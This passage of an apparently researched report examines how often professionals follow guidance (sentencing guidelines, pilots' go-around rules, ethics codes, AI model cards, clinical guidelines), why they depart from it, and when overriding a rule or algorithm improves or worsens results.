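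The commission's figures on types of punishment support a lower estimate. When the guidelines recommended more than six months in custody, 75.9% of defendants received more than six months. The punishment matched the recommendation in 71.8% of cases for shorter terms and 71.6% for probation. The type of punishment therefore matched the original recommendation in at most 76% of cases, without counting mismatches in length.

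A fair comparison between Virginia and the federal courts has to count permitted exceptions the same way in both. If exceptions count as compliance, the rates are 81.4% in Virginia and 68.8% in the federal courts. If they count as noncompliance, the rates are about 72% and 51.5%. The gap is then 13 to 21 points, compared with 30 in the headline figures. The comparison is still only approximate, because the two systems allow different exceptions and handle different crimes.

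Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how Virginia built its ranges. A bill in the Virginia General Assembly reproduces the original instructions, which required the commission to first calculate how long similar offenders had served. The commission based this on people released during a period that began in 1988. For nonviolent offenders with no violent record, the recommended sentences still follow time served before the state abolished parole in 1995. For violent offenders, they can be up to six times longer than past practice.

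The commission also studies judges' written reasons for disagreeing with the guidelines and proposes revisions to fit what judges do. According to minutes from the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2025), the revisions in its annual report take effect automatically unless the legislature acts. The recommended ranges are also fairly wide, so judges who prefer lighter sentences can often give them and still count as agreeing. Among sentences that fell within a recommended range of more than six months, 76% were below the midpoint.

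A high concurrence rate is weak evidence that the guidelines influence judges. If a committee sets a range by observing what judges already do, many sentences will fall inside it even if nobody reads the guidelines. To measure influence, researchers would need to compare these sentences with those in similar cases where the judge had no recommendation, or with those from before a range changed.

The requirement to write down reasons is a less convincing explanation for the gap. It may discourage a judge from making a small change that is hardly worth explaining, but federal judges also have to give reasons, and Virginia's judges do not always give them. The commission could not identify a reason in 621 cases outside the guidelines, which is between a sixth and a fifth of such cases, depending on which of its two published counts is correct. The most common reason for sentencing either above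 or below the guidelines was that the judge had accepted a plea agreement, so in Virginia too the lawyers share responsibility for many of the sentences.

Virginia's legislature elects the state's judges and decides whether to reappoint them, which could make judges reluctant to stray from the guidelines. But the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2022) reported that concurrence with its separate guidelines for probation violations had been only about 55% for several years from fiscal 2014. It rose in the first half of fiscal 2022, after a revision. Concern about reappointment cannot easily explain why the same judges followed one set of guidelines less often than the other by more than 20 percentage points. The gap more likely reflects how well each set fits the judges' own view of a proper sentence.

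Concurrence also varies within the state, from 63.3% in the Arlington area (based on only 120 cases) to 89.7% around Radford. The commission found no clear geographical pattern and suggests that unusual cases and the local availability of alternatives to prison may contribute.

### Pilots and unstable approaches

Airline pilots have a much more specific rule. An approach to landing is stable if, by a set height, the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps in position. That height is commonly 1,000 feet above the ground when pilots fly by instruments and 500 feet when they can see the runway. If the approach is unstable below that height, airline policy is usually for the crew to go around, which means stopping the landing, climbing away and trying again.

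Company policy requires crews to abandon an unstable approach, which is more binding than a clinical guideline, but crews very rarely comply. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95% to 97% of those.

Crews fly a stable approach, as required, about 96% of the time, but they fail to follow the instruction that applies once an approach has become unstable. An audit that combined the two requirements would produce a very flattering score and hide that failure almost completely. An audit of an AI company's pause commitment could hide a failure in the same way.

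The 3% figure is approximate. Blajev and Curtis took it from earlier industry analyses and did not measure it themselves. Organisations that track the rate told them privately that it had long been between 3% and 5%. A couple of airlines put theirs close to 100%, though nobody appears to have checked this independently. If those claims are accurate, a low rate is avoidable.

Airlines also differ in what they count as unstable. Most policies require a go-around when an approach exceeds even one limit, for example by being more than 20 knots too fast. But the monitoring systems that organisations described to the researchers report an approach only when it exceeds more than one. Crews probably continue to land at least as often after a single minor breach as after several, so counting every approach that required a go-around would be unlikely to show better adherence.

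The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots from around the world to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. It asked each pilot to recall either their last go-around or their last landing from an unstable approach. Pilots who had done both within five years received one of the two questions at random, which reduces the chance that the two groups contained different kinds of pilot.

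The pilots who described a landing had seen much less risk in the instability, rating it 2.36 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.20 among those who described a go-around. They also gave the instability little weight in their decision and named their own experience as the strongest influence. Pressure from colleagues to land played a small part, but company pressure was very low in both groups and fatigue made no measurable difference. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to consider one, compared with 13% of those who landed.

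Many of the pilots also thought the limits were unrealistic. When asked what limits they would set, pilots were content to be on the correct path by about 800 feet and to correct speed and descent rate as late as 500 feet. But those who landed and those who went around had similar views of the policy overall. In the randomly assigned groups, both agreed with it slightly, at 4.24 and 4.29 out of 6. Pilots who had landed also tended to say afterwards that they should have decided differently.

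The pilots all answered from memory, knowing how the flight had ended. A pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. The survey is therefore better evidence of how crews explain their decisions than of what caused them.

Airlines do little to enforce the policy. Fewer than half of the pilots who described an unstable landing said their company reprimands crews for it. The share was about the same among pilots who had gone around, so fear of punishment does not seem to explain why some crews complied. Very few in either group expected a reprimand for going around.

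Many airline managers did not know how often their crews complied. Blajev and Curtis report that only 42% of 128 managers offered an estimate for their own airline. The estimates ranged from zero to 100% and averaged 34%, more than ten times the industry rate, though some of these managers may have worked for unusually compliant airlines. Yet 91% of the managers worked for companies that already analysed flight data. More than a third did not agree that they personally debriefed every crew that broke the policy.

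The managers who responded were a small minority of those who opened the survey, and were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Curtis (2017) later recommended new international standards that would require airlines to track their go-around compliance and recommend that they set targets for it.

### Software developers and AI documentation

Research on software developers has looked at a different question, whether reading a code of ethics changes their decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that describes the code as a basis for ethical decision making. Only 39 of the 105 professional developers in the study already knew that the code existed.

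The researchers asked these professionals and 63 students to imagine that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to the same 11 dilemmas, most of which came from questions developers had posted online. For each dilemma, participants could choose between two actions or say they were unsure.

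The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, in either group. In one dilemma, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work from home. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who did not.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56, the results would have to differ by roughly 19 percentage points to be statistically significant if opinion were evenly split, and by more after allowing for 11 separate tests. Some gaps were not trivial. In a dilemma about collecting user data, 28% of students who saw the code chose a particular option, compared with 44% of those who did not. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only what the code adds to a general appeal to behave well.

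The developers also said only what they would do. Nobody observed them at work, so their answers do not provide an adherence rate. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no effect.

One unplanned result concerned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal was willing to write similar software in the experiment, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. Knowing about the scandal may have made students less willing, or students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

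Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, has guidelines that encourage them to write a model card for each model. The card is a short description with standard sections on matters such as the model's training, performance and limitations. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models that were on the site on 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111, fewer than half.

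The cards that existed were often incomplete. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of them, but the limitations section in only 17.4% and the evaluation section in 15.4%. Including models with no card, only about 7% had a completed limitations section.

The rate looks better for the models that people used. Models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. Among the cards of the 100 most popular models, 47% had a section on evaluation and 39% had one on limitations, though this means most still left out limitations. Many of the less-used models may have been experiments or copies that their owners never expected others to use, so it is debatable whether they should all count as eligible cases.

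A filled-in section does not prove that the developer worked carefully. Liang and colleagues detected sections by searching for keywords, so they could not tell whether the contents were accurate or useful. Only 2.0% of model cards had a section on environmental impact, and software had generated about 85% of those sections from a template. Templates are an easy way to raise the rate, but they let a developer satisfy the guideline without considering the subject. As with medical records, a missing section does not prove that nobody did the work.

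Lack of time only partly excuses the missing documentation. For the study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. An outsider could not have known everything the original developers knew, but the developers clearly had time to write at least a basic card.

Both studies date from an earlier period of AI development. The number of models on Hugging Face was doubling every 22 weeks when the researchers collected their data, so the population of developers has almost certainly changed. The figures are a historical baseline for voluntary documentation and should not be used to describe how engineers at large AI companies behave now.

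### The professions compared

People don't reliably follow a rule more often when it is more binding. Pilots have the lowest compliance rate in the table, even though theirs is the only rule that an employer imposes, and Virginia's voluntary guidelines have the highest. The measurements also vary too much in quality to rank the rates fairly.

| Profession | Rule | Force of the rule | Adherence | Quality of the measurement |
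|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | Sentence within the guideline range | Advisory, but courts must calculate the range | 51.5%, or 62.3% after removing permitted departures | Good: nearly every case, though prosecutors influence many sentences |
| Virginia judges | Felony sentencing guidelines | Voluntary, but the law requires a written reason for disagreeing | 81.4%, or about 72% without the lowered minimum | Fair: large official count with generous allowances |
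| Virginia judges | Probation violation guidelines before their revision | Voluntary | About 55% | Fair: official count from earlier years |
| Airline pilots | Go around if the approach is unstable | Company policy, seldom enforced | About 3% | Fair to weak: consistent industry estimates, but definitions vary |
| Software developers | ACM code of ethics | Voluntary professional code | No rate; no significant effect on stated choices | Weak: randomised, but small and hypothetical |
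| Developers sharing AI models | Publish a complete model card | Voluntary site guideline | Fewer than half had a card; 17.4% of cards covered limitations | Fair for 2022: very large count, but based on keywords |

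## Why professionals depart from guidance

Professionals depart from guidance because they do not know it, disagree with it, doubt that it will work, forget it or lack the means to follow it. Many also dislike losing autonomy, but in medicine this seems to explain only some of the departures. Each cause needs a different remedy, so anyone who wants to raise adherence should find the cause first. Explaining the evidence for hand washing, for example, will not help nurses whose soap dispensers are empty.

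### Four steps from awareness to adherence

*The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (Pathman, Konrad and colleagues, 1996) proposes that doctors first become aware of a guideline, then agree with it, then decide to adopt it, and finally adhere to it regularly. The researchers tested this model with a questionnaire sent to 3,014 family physicians and paediatricians in nine US states, two thirds of whom replied. The questions covered recommendations to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and to use the acellular whooping cough vaccine for a child's fourth and fifth doses.

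| Step | Hepatitis B | Change in points | Whooping cough | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 98.4% | −1.6 | 89.8% | −10.2 |
| Agreed | 70.4% | −28.0 | 66.5% | −23.3 |
| Adopted | 77.7% | +7.3 | 46.3% | −20.2 |
| Adhered | 30.1% | −47.6 | 35.2% | −11.1 |

Doctors followed the hepatitis B and whooping cough recommendations at similar rates, but they dropped out at different stages. Nearly all doctors knew about the hepatitis B recommendation, so publicity would have achieved little. Most had decided to follow it, but fewer than a third did so regularly. For whooping cough, doctors dropped out at every stage, with the largest losses before they had decided to change anything.

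More doctors adopted the hepatitis B recommendation than agreed with it, because 11% adopted it without agreeing. The published figures imply that only about 4% agreed but did not adopt it. Professionals evidently follow some advice they do not agree with, perhaps because colleagues, patients or employers expect it.

In an earlier study of the same vaccine, *Universal hepatitis B immunization of infants*, Freed, Bordley and colleagues (1994) first surveyed doctors three months after a US advisory committee recommended immunizing all infants. 82% of paediatricians and 48% of family physicians had heard of the recommendation, but only 37% and 23% agreed that all newborns in their practice needed the vaccine. Eight months later, after the two specialties' own academies had also recommended it, agreement had risen to 66% among paediatricians and 32% among family physicians. The academies may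 have persuaded some doctors, but doctors had also had more time to get used to the idea. Cost and a dislike of giving several injections were among the factors associated with low adoption.

Researchers have since used the four steps to find where professionals drop away from other kinds of guidance. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies of 29 recommendations and found a median adherence rate of 34%. The largest drop came between adoption and adherence for drug recommendations, and between awareness and agreement for recommendations on medical management.

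That 34% is well below the 53% to 60% in the large record reviews, probably partly because Pathman and colleagues counted doctors who regularly follow a recommendation, while the record reviews counted cases. If every doctor in a clinic vaccinated 60% of eligible infants, the clinic's records would show 60% adherence, but a count of doctors who regularly vaccinate might find none. The survey figures help show where the losses occur, but they are poor estimates of how many patients receive the recommended care.

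Professionals can also be aware of guidelines on a subject without knowing the local ones. At a teaching hospital in Khartoum, 92% of doctors knew of guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% said they used them, but adherence was 38%, according to *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital*. The doctors tended to use international guidelines instead of the Sudanese ones, possibly because training programmes did not cover the Sudanese guidelines and few copies circulated.

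The last of the four steps covers several possible failures. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* describes a longer, seven-step path that includes whether clinicians feel able to deliver the treatment and remember to prescribe it, and whether the patient accepts it and keeps taking it. If a record shows only "not given", a reader cannot tell whether the doctor forgot the treatment or the patient was reluctant to take it.

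### Barriers to following a guideline

In *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999) collected 120 surveys from 76 published studies and sorted the obstacles into seven groups. Two concern knowledge, four concern attitudes, and the last covers external obstacles that stop a willing and well-informed doctor.

| Barrier | Surveys | Median share of doctors affected | Range |
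|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware that the guideline exists | 46 | 54.5% | 1% to 84% |
| Unfamiliar with what it recommends | 31 | 56.5% | 0% to 89% |
| Disagree with the specific guideline | 33 | Not given | 1% to 91% |
| Lack confidence in their own ability | 19 | 13% | 1% to 65% |
| Doubt that it will produce results | 8 | 26% | 8% to 90% |
| Find old habits hard to change | 14 | 42% | 23% to 66% |
| Face outside obstacles | 34 | Not given | Not given |

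The medians cannot be used to rank the barriers, because each row covers different guidelines and different doctors. The median for awareness is also identical to the median response rate the paper gives for the same surveys, which may be a coincidence or an error. The ranges are more informative. In one survey almost every doctor knew of the guideline, while in another most had never heard of it, so a result from one hospital is weak evidence about another.

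Of the 120 surveys, 70 asked about only one type of barrier, and none asked about more than five. A hospital that asks its staff only about their knowledge is likely to decide that they need training, whatever the real problem is.

Doctors can be aware of a guideline without knowing what it recommends. Only three surveys measured both, and in all three, more doctors were unfamiliar with the content than unaware of the guideline. Asking doctors whether they have heard of a guideline is therefore a weak test of whether they know its content.

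Lack of confidence and doubts about results mostly affect prevention and counselling, which may help explain why these had such low rates in the US record review. In an example from Cabana and colleagues, counselling smokers may raise the share who quit from 3% to 5%, a large benefit across a whole population. But a doctor who counsels 100 smokers will see about 95 continue to smoke, and cannot tell which two of the five who quit did so because of the advice. Many doctors who agree with the recommendation conclude that counselling doesn't work and stop offering it.

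Habit was a problem for more than 20% of doctors in each of the 14 surveys that asked about it. The highest figure, 66%, came from a survey about which position infants should sleep in. Cabana and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that doctors find it harder to drop an established practice than to add a new one. The high adherence to prohibitions in the Australian studies may be consistent with this, because many of those prohibitions concerned treatments that doctors probably had no habit of giving.

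Outside obstacles can stop even a doctor with none of these problems from following guidance. For instance, a hospital without an anaesthetist on duty around the clock may struggle to follow guidance on reducing planned caesarean deliveries. Patients can resist a recommendation, but they can also raise adherence, as when women ask for a mammogram.

The list is incomplete. Nearly all the surveys offered fixed answers chosen by the researchers, and none covered discomfort with uncertainty, the urge to treat even when no treatment works, the influence of drug company representatives or the fear of standing out from colleagues. The doctors also reported what they believed was stopping them from following guidance, which may differ from the actual causes.

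### How much autonomy explains

Surveys give only limited support to the idea that doctors ignore guidelines mainly to protect their autonomy. In the 30 surveys pooled by Farquhar and colleagues, 53% of respondents thought guidelines were intended to cut costs, 41% expected more litigation or disciplinary action, 34% complained of lost autonomy and oversimplified medicine, and 30% found guidelines impractical and too rigid for individual patients. But 70% believed guidelines were meant to improve care, and the reviewers concluded that negative attitudes are not the major barrier to putting guidelines into practice.

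The 34% is a rough figure. Only 12 of the surveys covered the point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 47%. The item also combined two complaints, so it cannot show how many doctors object to losing autonomy and how many simply find guidelines crude. Doctors who resent guidelines may also be less likely to answer questionnaires about them. The reviewers excluded surveys with response rates below 60% and found no significant difference when they analysed only those above 75%, which somewhat eases this concern.

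A more serious limitation is that the review measured opinions, not behaviour, so it cannot show whether the doctors who complained about autonomy were the ones who departed from guidelines. A doctor's opinion of guidelines in general also does not reliably predict their view of a particular one, and a doctor who dislikes "cookbook medicine" may still accept most individual guidelines. Cabana and colleagues found that at least 10% of doctors disagreed in 41 of 43 survey questions about guidelines in general, but in only 29 of 47 about specific guidelines.

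Professionals often depart from guidance they approve of. *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* reports a survey of 260 Dutch general practitioners, in which 97% called their national guidelines useful and 94% believed the guidelines had a sound basis in evidence. Yet 35% had difficulty changing their routines to follow them, and 14% said they lacked some of the necessary knowledge or skills. On average, the doctors estimated their own adherence at 77%. Their estimates were highest for referrals, at 94%, and lowest for patient education and rehabilitation, at 57%.

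More recent studies also point to a mixture of causes. Bierbaum, Rapport and colleagues (2020), in *Clinicians' attitudes and perceived barriers and facilitators to cancer treatment clinical practice*, reviewed 15 studies of clinicians who treat cancer. The clinicians worried that guidelines were out of date or based on weak evidence, and reported organisational and patient-related obstacles. The reviewers mention that earlier research raised concerns about autonomy, oversimplification and the difficulty of adapting treatment to a patient's needs. In *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden*, 76% of respondents reported regularly using a Scandinavian guideline that nobody had actively promoted. The main barriers were a lack of organisational support and resources. The guideline had few competitors in the region, which may have made it easier to accept.

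These surveys suggest that a substantial minority of doctors object to guidelines on grounds of autonomy, but that most departures involve other reasons. The evidence is not conclusive, because doctors may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they trust their own judgement more than the guideline.

### Doctors as patients

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used records of what patients did and found that doctors and their families followed guidelines less closely than other patients. This suggests that ignorance is not the main reason professionals depart from guidance.

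The researchers used Swedish national records to study 63 guidelines on prescription drugs, such as taking statins after a heart attack or avoiding certain sleeping pills in old age. They counted a patient as having access to expertise if the patient, or the patient's partner, parent or child, was a doctor. For each guideline, they checked whether the patients it covered had bought the drug. The data included nearly 5.9 million people, about 149,000 of whom had access to expertise at some point.

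Patients who were neither doctors nor close relatives of doctors followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. Among doctors and their close relatives of similar age, sex, income, education and place of residence, the rate was 50.6%, or 3.8 percentage points lower. The gap was 8.4 points for doctors alone and 1.8 points for close relatives alone.

Ignorance cannot explain this pattern, because the people best placed to understand the guidelines followed them least. Wealth is also an unlikely explanation, since richer patients in the data generally adhered more. Any greater comfort doctors have with taking medicines does not seem to explain the gap either, since it was similar for guidelines that recommend a drug (2.9 points) and guidelines that warn against one (3.4 points).

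Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that expertise gives people the information or confidence to disregard advice they do not think is in their interest. Consistent with this, the gap was largest, at 5.2 points, for guidelines on antibiotics, which restrict some drugs more for public health than for the patient's benefit. The gap should also be larger for guidelines with weaker support, and it was for drugs in pregnancy, at 2.3 points for the weaker warnings and 1.2 for the stronger ones. For other guidelines the gaps were 3.7 and 3.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

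Ignorance may still matter for everyone else. Expertise may raise adherence by removing ignorance but lower it by more by adding confidence, and the study can measure only the net effect. The gap between experts and ordinary patients is also small compared with the 45.6 points by which ordinary patients fell short of full adherence.

Above all, the study measures doctors as patients, not as prescribers. A doctor may take risks with her own health that she would not take with a patient's, and she can judge her own symptoms and preferences better than a patient's. A purchase usually depends on both the prescriber and the patient, so the data cannot show which of them departed from the guideline. For prescribers, Finkelstein and colleagues cite Abaluck and others, who used clinical notes to argue that most departures do not come from a lack of awareness.

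### Vague, controversial and disruptive advice

Low adherence is partly due to the guidance itself. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) compared 47 recommendations from ten Dutch national guidelines. For three months, 61 general practitioners filled in a form after every consultation covered by one of the guidelines. They followed the recommendations in 61% of 12,880 decisions. Most Dutch general practitioners know a new national guideline within a year, so lack of awareness probably explains few of the departures.

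Researchers rated each recommendation for attributes that might affect its use. The doctors followed controversial recommendations in 35% of decisions and uncontroversial ones in 68%. They followed vague recommendations in 36% of decisions and clear ones in 67%. The rate was 44% for recommendations that required a change of routine and 67% for those that did not. Good evidence made a smaller difference, with rates of 71% for recommendations based on research and 57% for the others.

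These differences are large, but controversy, vagueness and disruption of routines together accounted for only 17% of the variation in adherence. Even if the doctors had followed vague recommendations as often as clear ones, their overall adherence would have risen only from 61% to 67%.

The study also cannot show that rewriting a recommendation would change behaviour. The researchers agreed only moderately when they rated the attributes separately, and settled their differences by discussion. They acknowledged that some recommendations probably described what doctors were already prepared to do, a problem that also affects Virginia's sentencing guidelines. Vague wording may also lower the measured rate of compliance without affecting care, because a doctor and an assessor can interpret it differently. Still, checking the wording takes little effort, and an organisation should do it before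 blaming readers for departing from the guidance.

### Time, cost and fear of litigation

Lack of time is a common explanation, but it does not apply equally to all guidance. Cabana and colleagues found that at least 10% of doctors named it in 11 of 17 survey questions. Lack of time was not a barrier to referring women for mammograms or to managing fever. A referral takes a few moments, while a conversation about drinking or diet can take up much of an appointment. Counselling also demands skill and confidence, so a doctor who says there is no time for it may also lack one or both of these.

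Poor reimbursement and higher practice costs were also common complaints in those surveys. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because patients in Sweden pay little for treatment or medicines and still adhered only 54.4% of the time. The belief that guidelines exist to save money can also make doctors distrust the advice. Farquhar and colleagues found only limited evidence that guidelines reduce costs, and noted that they can increase spending when doctors have been underusing an effective treatment.

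Fear of litigation can lead professionals to depart from guidance or to follow it. A doctor who worries about being sued for missing a rare disease may order a scan that the guideline advises against. A doctor who expects a court to use the guideline as its standard has a reason to follow it. In the pooled surveys, 41% of clinicians expected guidelines to increase litigation or disciplinary action, but this figure does not measure how many departed from a guideline for that reason.

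### Finding the cause

A manager who has found a low rate can narrow down the cause in six steps.

1. Check that the shortfall is real. Remove valid exceptions, and look for care that staff gave but did not record.
2. Break the departures down by recommendation, practitioner, patient and time. If almost everyone departs from one recommendation, suspect its wording or the working conditions. If a few people depart from many, start with them and the patients they treat.
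3. Test knowledge with a short written case. Ask staff what they would do and what the guideline recommends, because many will say that they know it.
4. Ask anonymously whether they agree with the recommendation in that case, expect it to work, feel able to carry it out and have decided to follow it.
5. Watch the work, and look for missing equipment, staff or reminders.
6. Choose a sample of recent departures and ask the practitioner about each one soon afterwards, to separate overrides from lapses.

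The last step also reveals cases the first one missed. *Beyond the threshold* points out that a physician may consult a guideline, decide that it does not apply to the patient and still be counted as having ignored it.

Counting the reasons for departures shows how much each remedy could achieve. Suppose doctors followed a recommendation in 55 of 100 eligible cases. Interviews about the other 45 suggest that the doctor did not know the recommendation in 5, disagreed with it in 10, forgot it in 18 and could not get the necessary test in 12. Even perfect teaching would raise adherence only to 60%, while a perfect reminder could raise it to 73%. Actual gains would be smaller, partly because causes overlap. Cabana and colleagues warn that a reminder that works where forgetfulness is the only problem may fail where doctors also reject the advice.

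The same analysis applies to other professions. Most of the software developers in the experiment on the ACM code had never heard of the code, so they failed at the first step, knowing that the guidance exists. The pilots who landed from unstable approaches saw little danger in them, which is closer to doubting that the rule was necessary.

Practitioners' explanations are self-reports, and some will find it easier to admit forgetting a rule than rejecting it. The signs below therefore work best together.

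| Likely cause | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| Unaware or unfamiliar | Staff cannot give the recommendation for a written case |
| Disagreement with the advice | Staff give it correctly but reject it, and their departures are deliberate |
| Objection to losing autonomy | The same people override many unrelated recommendations, including some they consider sound |
| Lack of confidence | Departures cluster in tasks that need a particular skill, and trained staff do better |
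| Doubt about results | Staff can do the task but say that it rarely helps |
| Habit or forgetting | Staff agree and intend to comply, but the old practice continues or adherence rises only after a prompt |
| Lack of time or resources | Most staff do worse on busy shifts or where supplies are short |
| Cost | Adherence varies with the patient's insurance or the way the practice is paid |
| Fear of litigation | Staff add tests or treatments that the guidance advises against, and mention possible complaints |
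| Vague guidance | Nearly everyone scores badly on one recommendation, and auditors disagree about the same cases |
| Patient's choice | The record shows that staff offered the care and the patient refused it |

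## When a departure is sound judgement and when it is error

A departure is sound when the practitioner knows something that makes the guidance wrong for that case, and an error when the practitioner only thinks they do. A single case rarely shows which it was, but studies of doctors, hiring managers and bail judges found that departures did not help on average. About 10% of the judges still did better than the algorithm they overrode. Forbidding departures can also do harm, as it did to US patients when states turned flexible advice on opioids into fixed limits.

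### The case for discretion

Committees write rules for typical cases, and the evidence can change before they revise them. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) describe such a change for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*. US guidelines from 2006 and 2008 recommended aspirin for patients with the lowest risk score. Later guidelines suggested anticoagulants, which thin the blood more strongly, for some of the same patients. A doctor who had already prescribed anticoagulants to those patients would have departed from the guideline in force at the time, but the later guidelines would have supported the decision.

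The practitioner may also know a fact that the rule leaves out. Paul Meehl, a US psychologist, gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The example is convincing because a broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost certain to keep the professor at home. Professionals are usually tempted to override a rule on weaker evidence, such as a patient seeming frail or an applicant interviewing well. Such impressions are common and their effect is uncertain, so a professional can easily mistake one for an exception as clear as the broken leg.

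Meehl thought that formulas usually predict better than people. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. A later assessment of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), concludes that his view has stood up extremely well. But comparing judgement with a formula does not settle whether people should be free to override one. A professional who sees the formula's answer and also knows a relevant fact it omits, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, could, in principle, predict better than either the formula or unaided judgement.

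### When overriding pays

Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases. An expert overrides it correctly in 60 of the 100 exceptions, but also overrides it wrongly in 90 of the 900 cases where the rule is right. The expert gets 900 + 60 − 90 = 870 right answers, 30 fewer than by following the rule every time.

With 60 exceptions caught, overriding helps on balance only if the expert wrongly overrides fewer than 60 of the 900, or 6.7%. More than half of all overrides must therefore be correct. This expert made 150 overrides, and 40% were correct.

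The limit becomes much stricter as the rule improves. The table assumes that the expert always catches 60% of the exceptions.

| Cases the rule gets right, out of 1,000 | Exceptions caught | Highest tolerable rate of wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 180 of 300 | 25.7% |
| 800 | 120 of 200 | 15.0% |
| 900 | 60 of 100 | 6.7% |
| 950 | 30 of 50 | 3.2% |
| 990 | 6 of 10 | 0.6% |

The same habits of judgement can therefore improve results when a rule is crude and worsen them when it is good. An adherence rate does not show which is happening. If a rule is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and two experts each override it 100 times, both have 90% adherence. An expert who overrides it in exactly the 100 cases where it is wrong gets all 1,000 right. One who overrides it at random will make about 10 correct overrides and 90 wrong ones, and so get about 820 cases right.

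The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. If missing an exception does three times as much harm as a wrongful override, the first expert prevents more harm by catching 60 exceptions than they cause with 90 wrongful overrides. An organisation should set these weights before it sees the results, because someone who chooses them afterwards can justify almost any record. The calculation also assumes only two possible answers. Where there are more, an expert can correctly reject the rule's answer and still choose a wrong one.

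### Departures that made results worse

Hospital records do not show what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, so researchers cannot count the correct overrides from records alone. Abaluck and colleagues therefore combined records with randomised trials.

Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. Anticoagulants cut that risk by 68% on average, but they more than double the risk of major bleeding. US guidelines adopted the CHADS2 score to help doctors choose whom to treat. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke. The guidelines recommended an anticoagulant for patients with two points or more.

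The researchers studied 113,270 newly diagnosed patients and about 5,800 doctors in the US health service for military veterans between 2002 and 2013. They counted a doctor as aware of the guideline from the first time the doctor mentioned the score in a patient's notes. After that mention, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring ones. Aware doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

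Abaluck and colleagues judged those departures by using data from eight trials to estimate how much an anticoagulant would reduce each patient's risk of stroke. The estimates accounted for many characteristics that the score omits, so a departure from the guideline based on one of these could still count as sound. The doctors treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented, about as many as if they had chosen the same number of patients at random.

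Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 56.3% of those strokes, a relative improvement of 14%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that is about 28 more strokes prevented per 10,000 patients in a year. A rule that used everything the trials showed about stroke risk would have prevented 22% more strokes than the doctors did. Both comparisons hold the number of prescriptions fixed, so they measure how well doctors chose which patients to treat, not whether doctors treated too few.

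Doctors often say that they withhold anticoagulants from frail patients for fear of bleeding. The researchers tried moving prescriptions only between patients with a similar risk of death, and the best rule still prevented 19% more strokes. Records of falls, earlier bleeds and other signs of frailty explained little of the doctors' behaviour. The paper cites a survey in which doctors estimated the rate of brain haemorrhage from warfarin, the main anticoagulant at the time, at more than ten times the rate found in research. Many of these departures therefore look like sincere attempts to protect patients from a danger that doctors greatly overestimated.

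The trial results may not apply perfectly to veterans, and doctors may have known things that neither the trials nor the records contained. But if the doctors had been good at spotting who would benefit, the kinds of patients they preferred to treat should have gained more from the drug in the trials than the estimates predicted. Abaluck and colleagues found no sign of this. Their results describe the doctors as a group, so some individuals may still have made better choices than the score would have.

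The study also gives a reason not to trust every revision of a rule. A newer version of the score added vascular disease but gave it too much weight, so it would have performed only about as well as the old one.

Managers who overrule a hiring test appear to make a similar mistake. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same type of routine service job, comparable to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could consider the rating or hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. The median worker stayed 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

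Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about a quarter, so the ratings contained useful information. An exception here means that a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. On average, the 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

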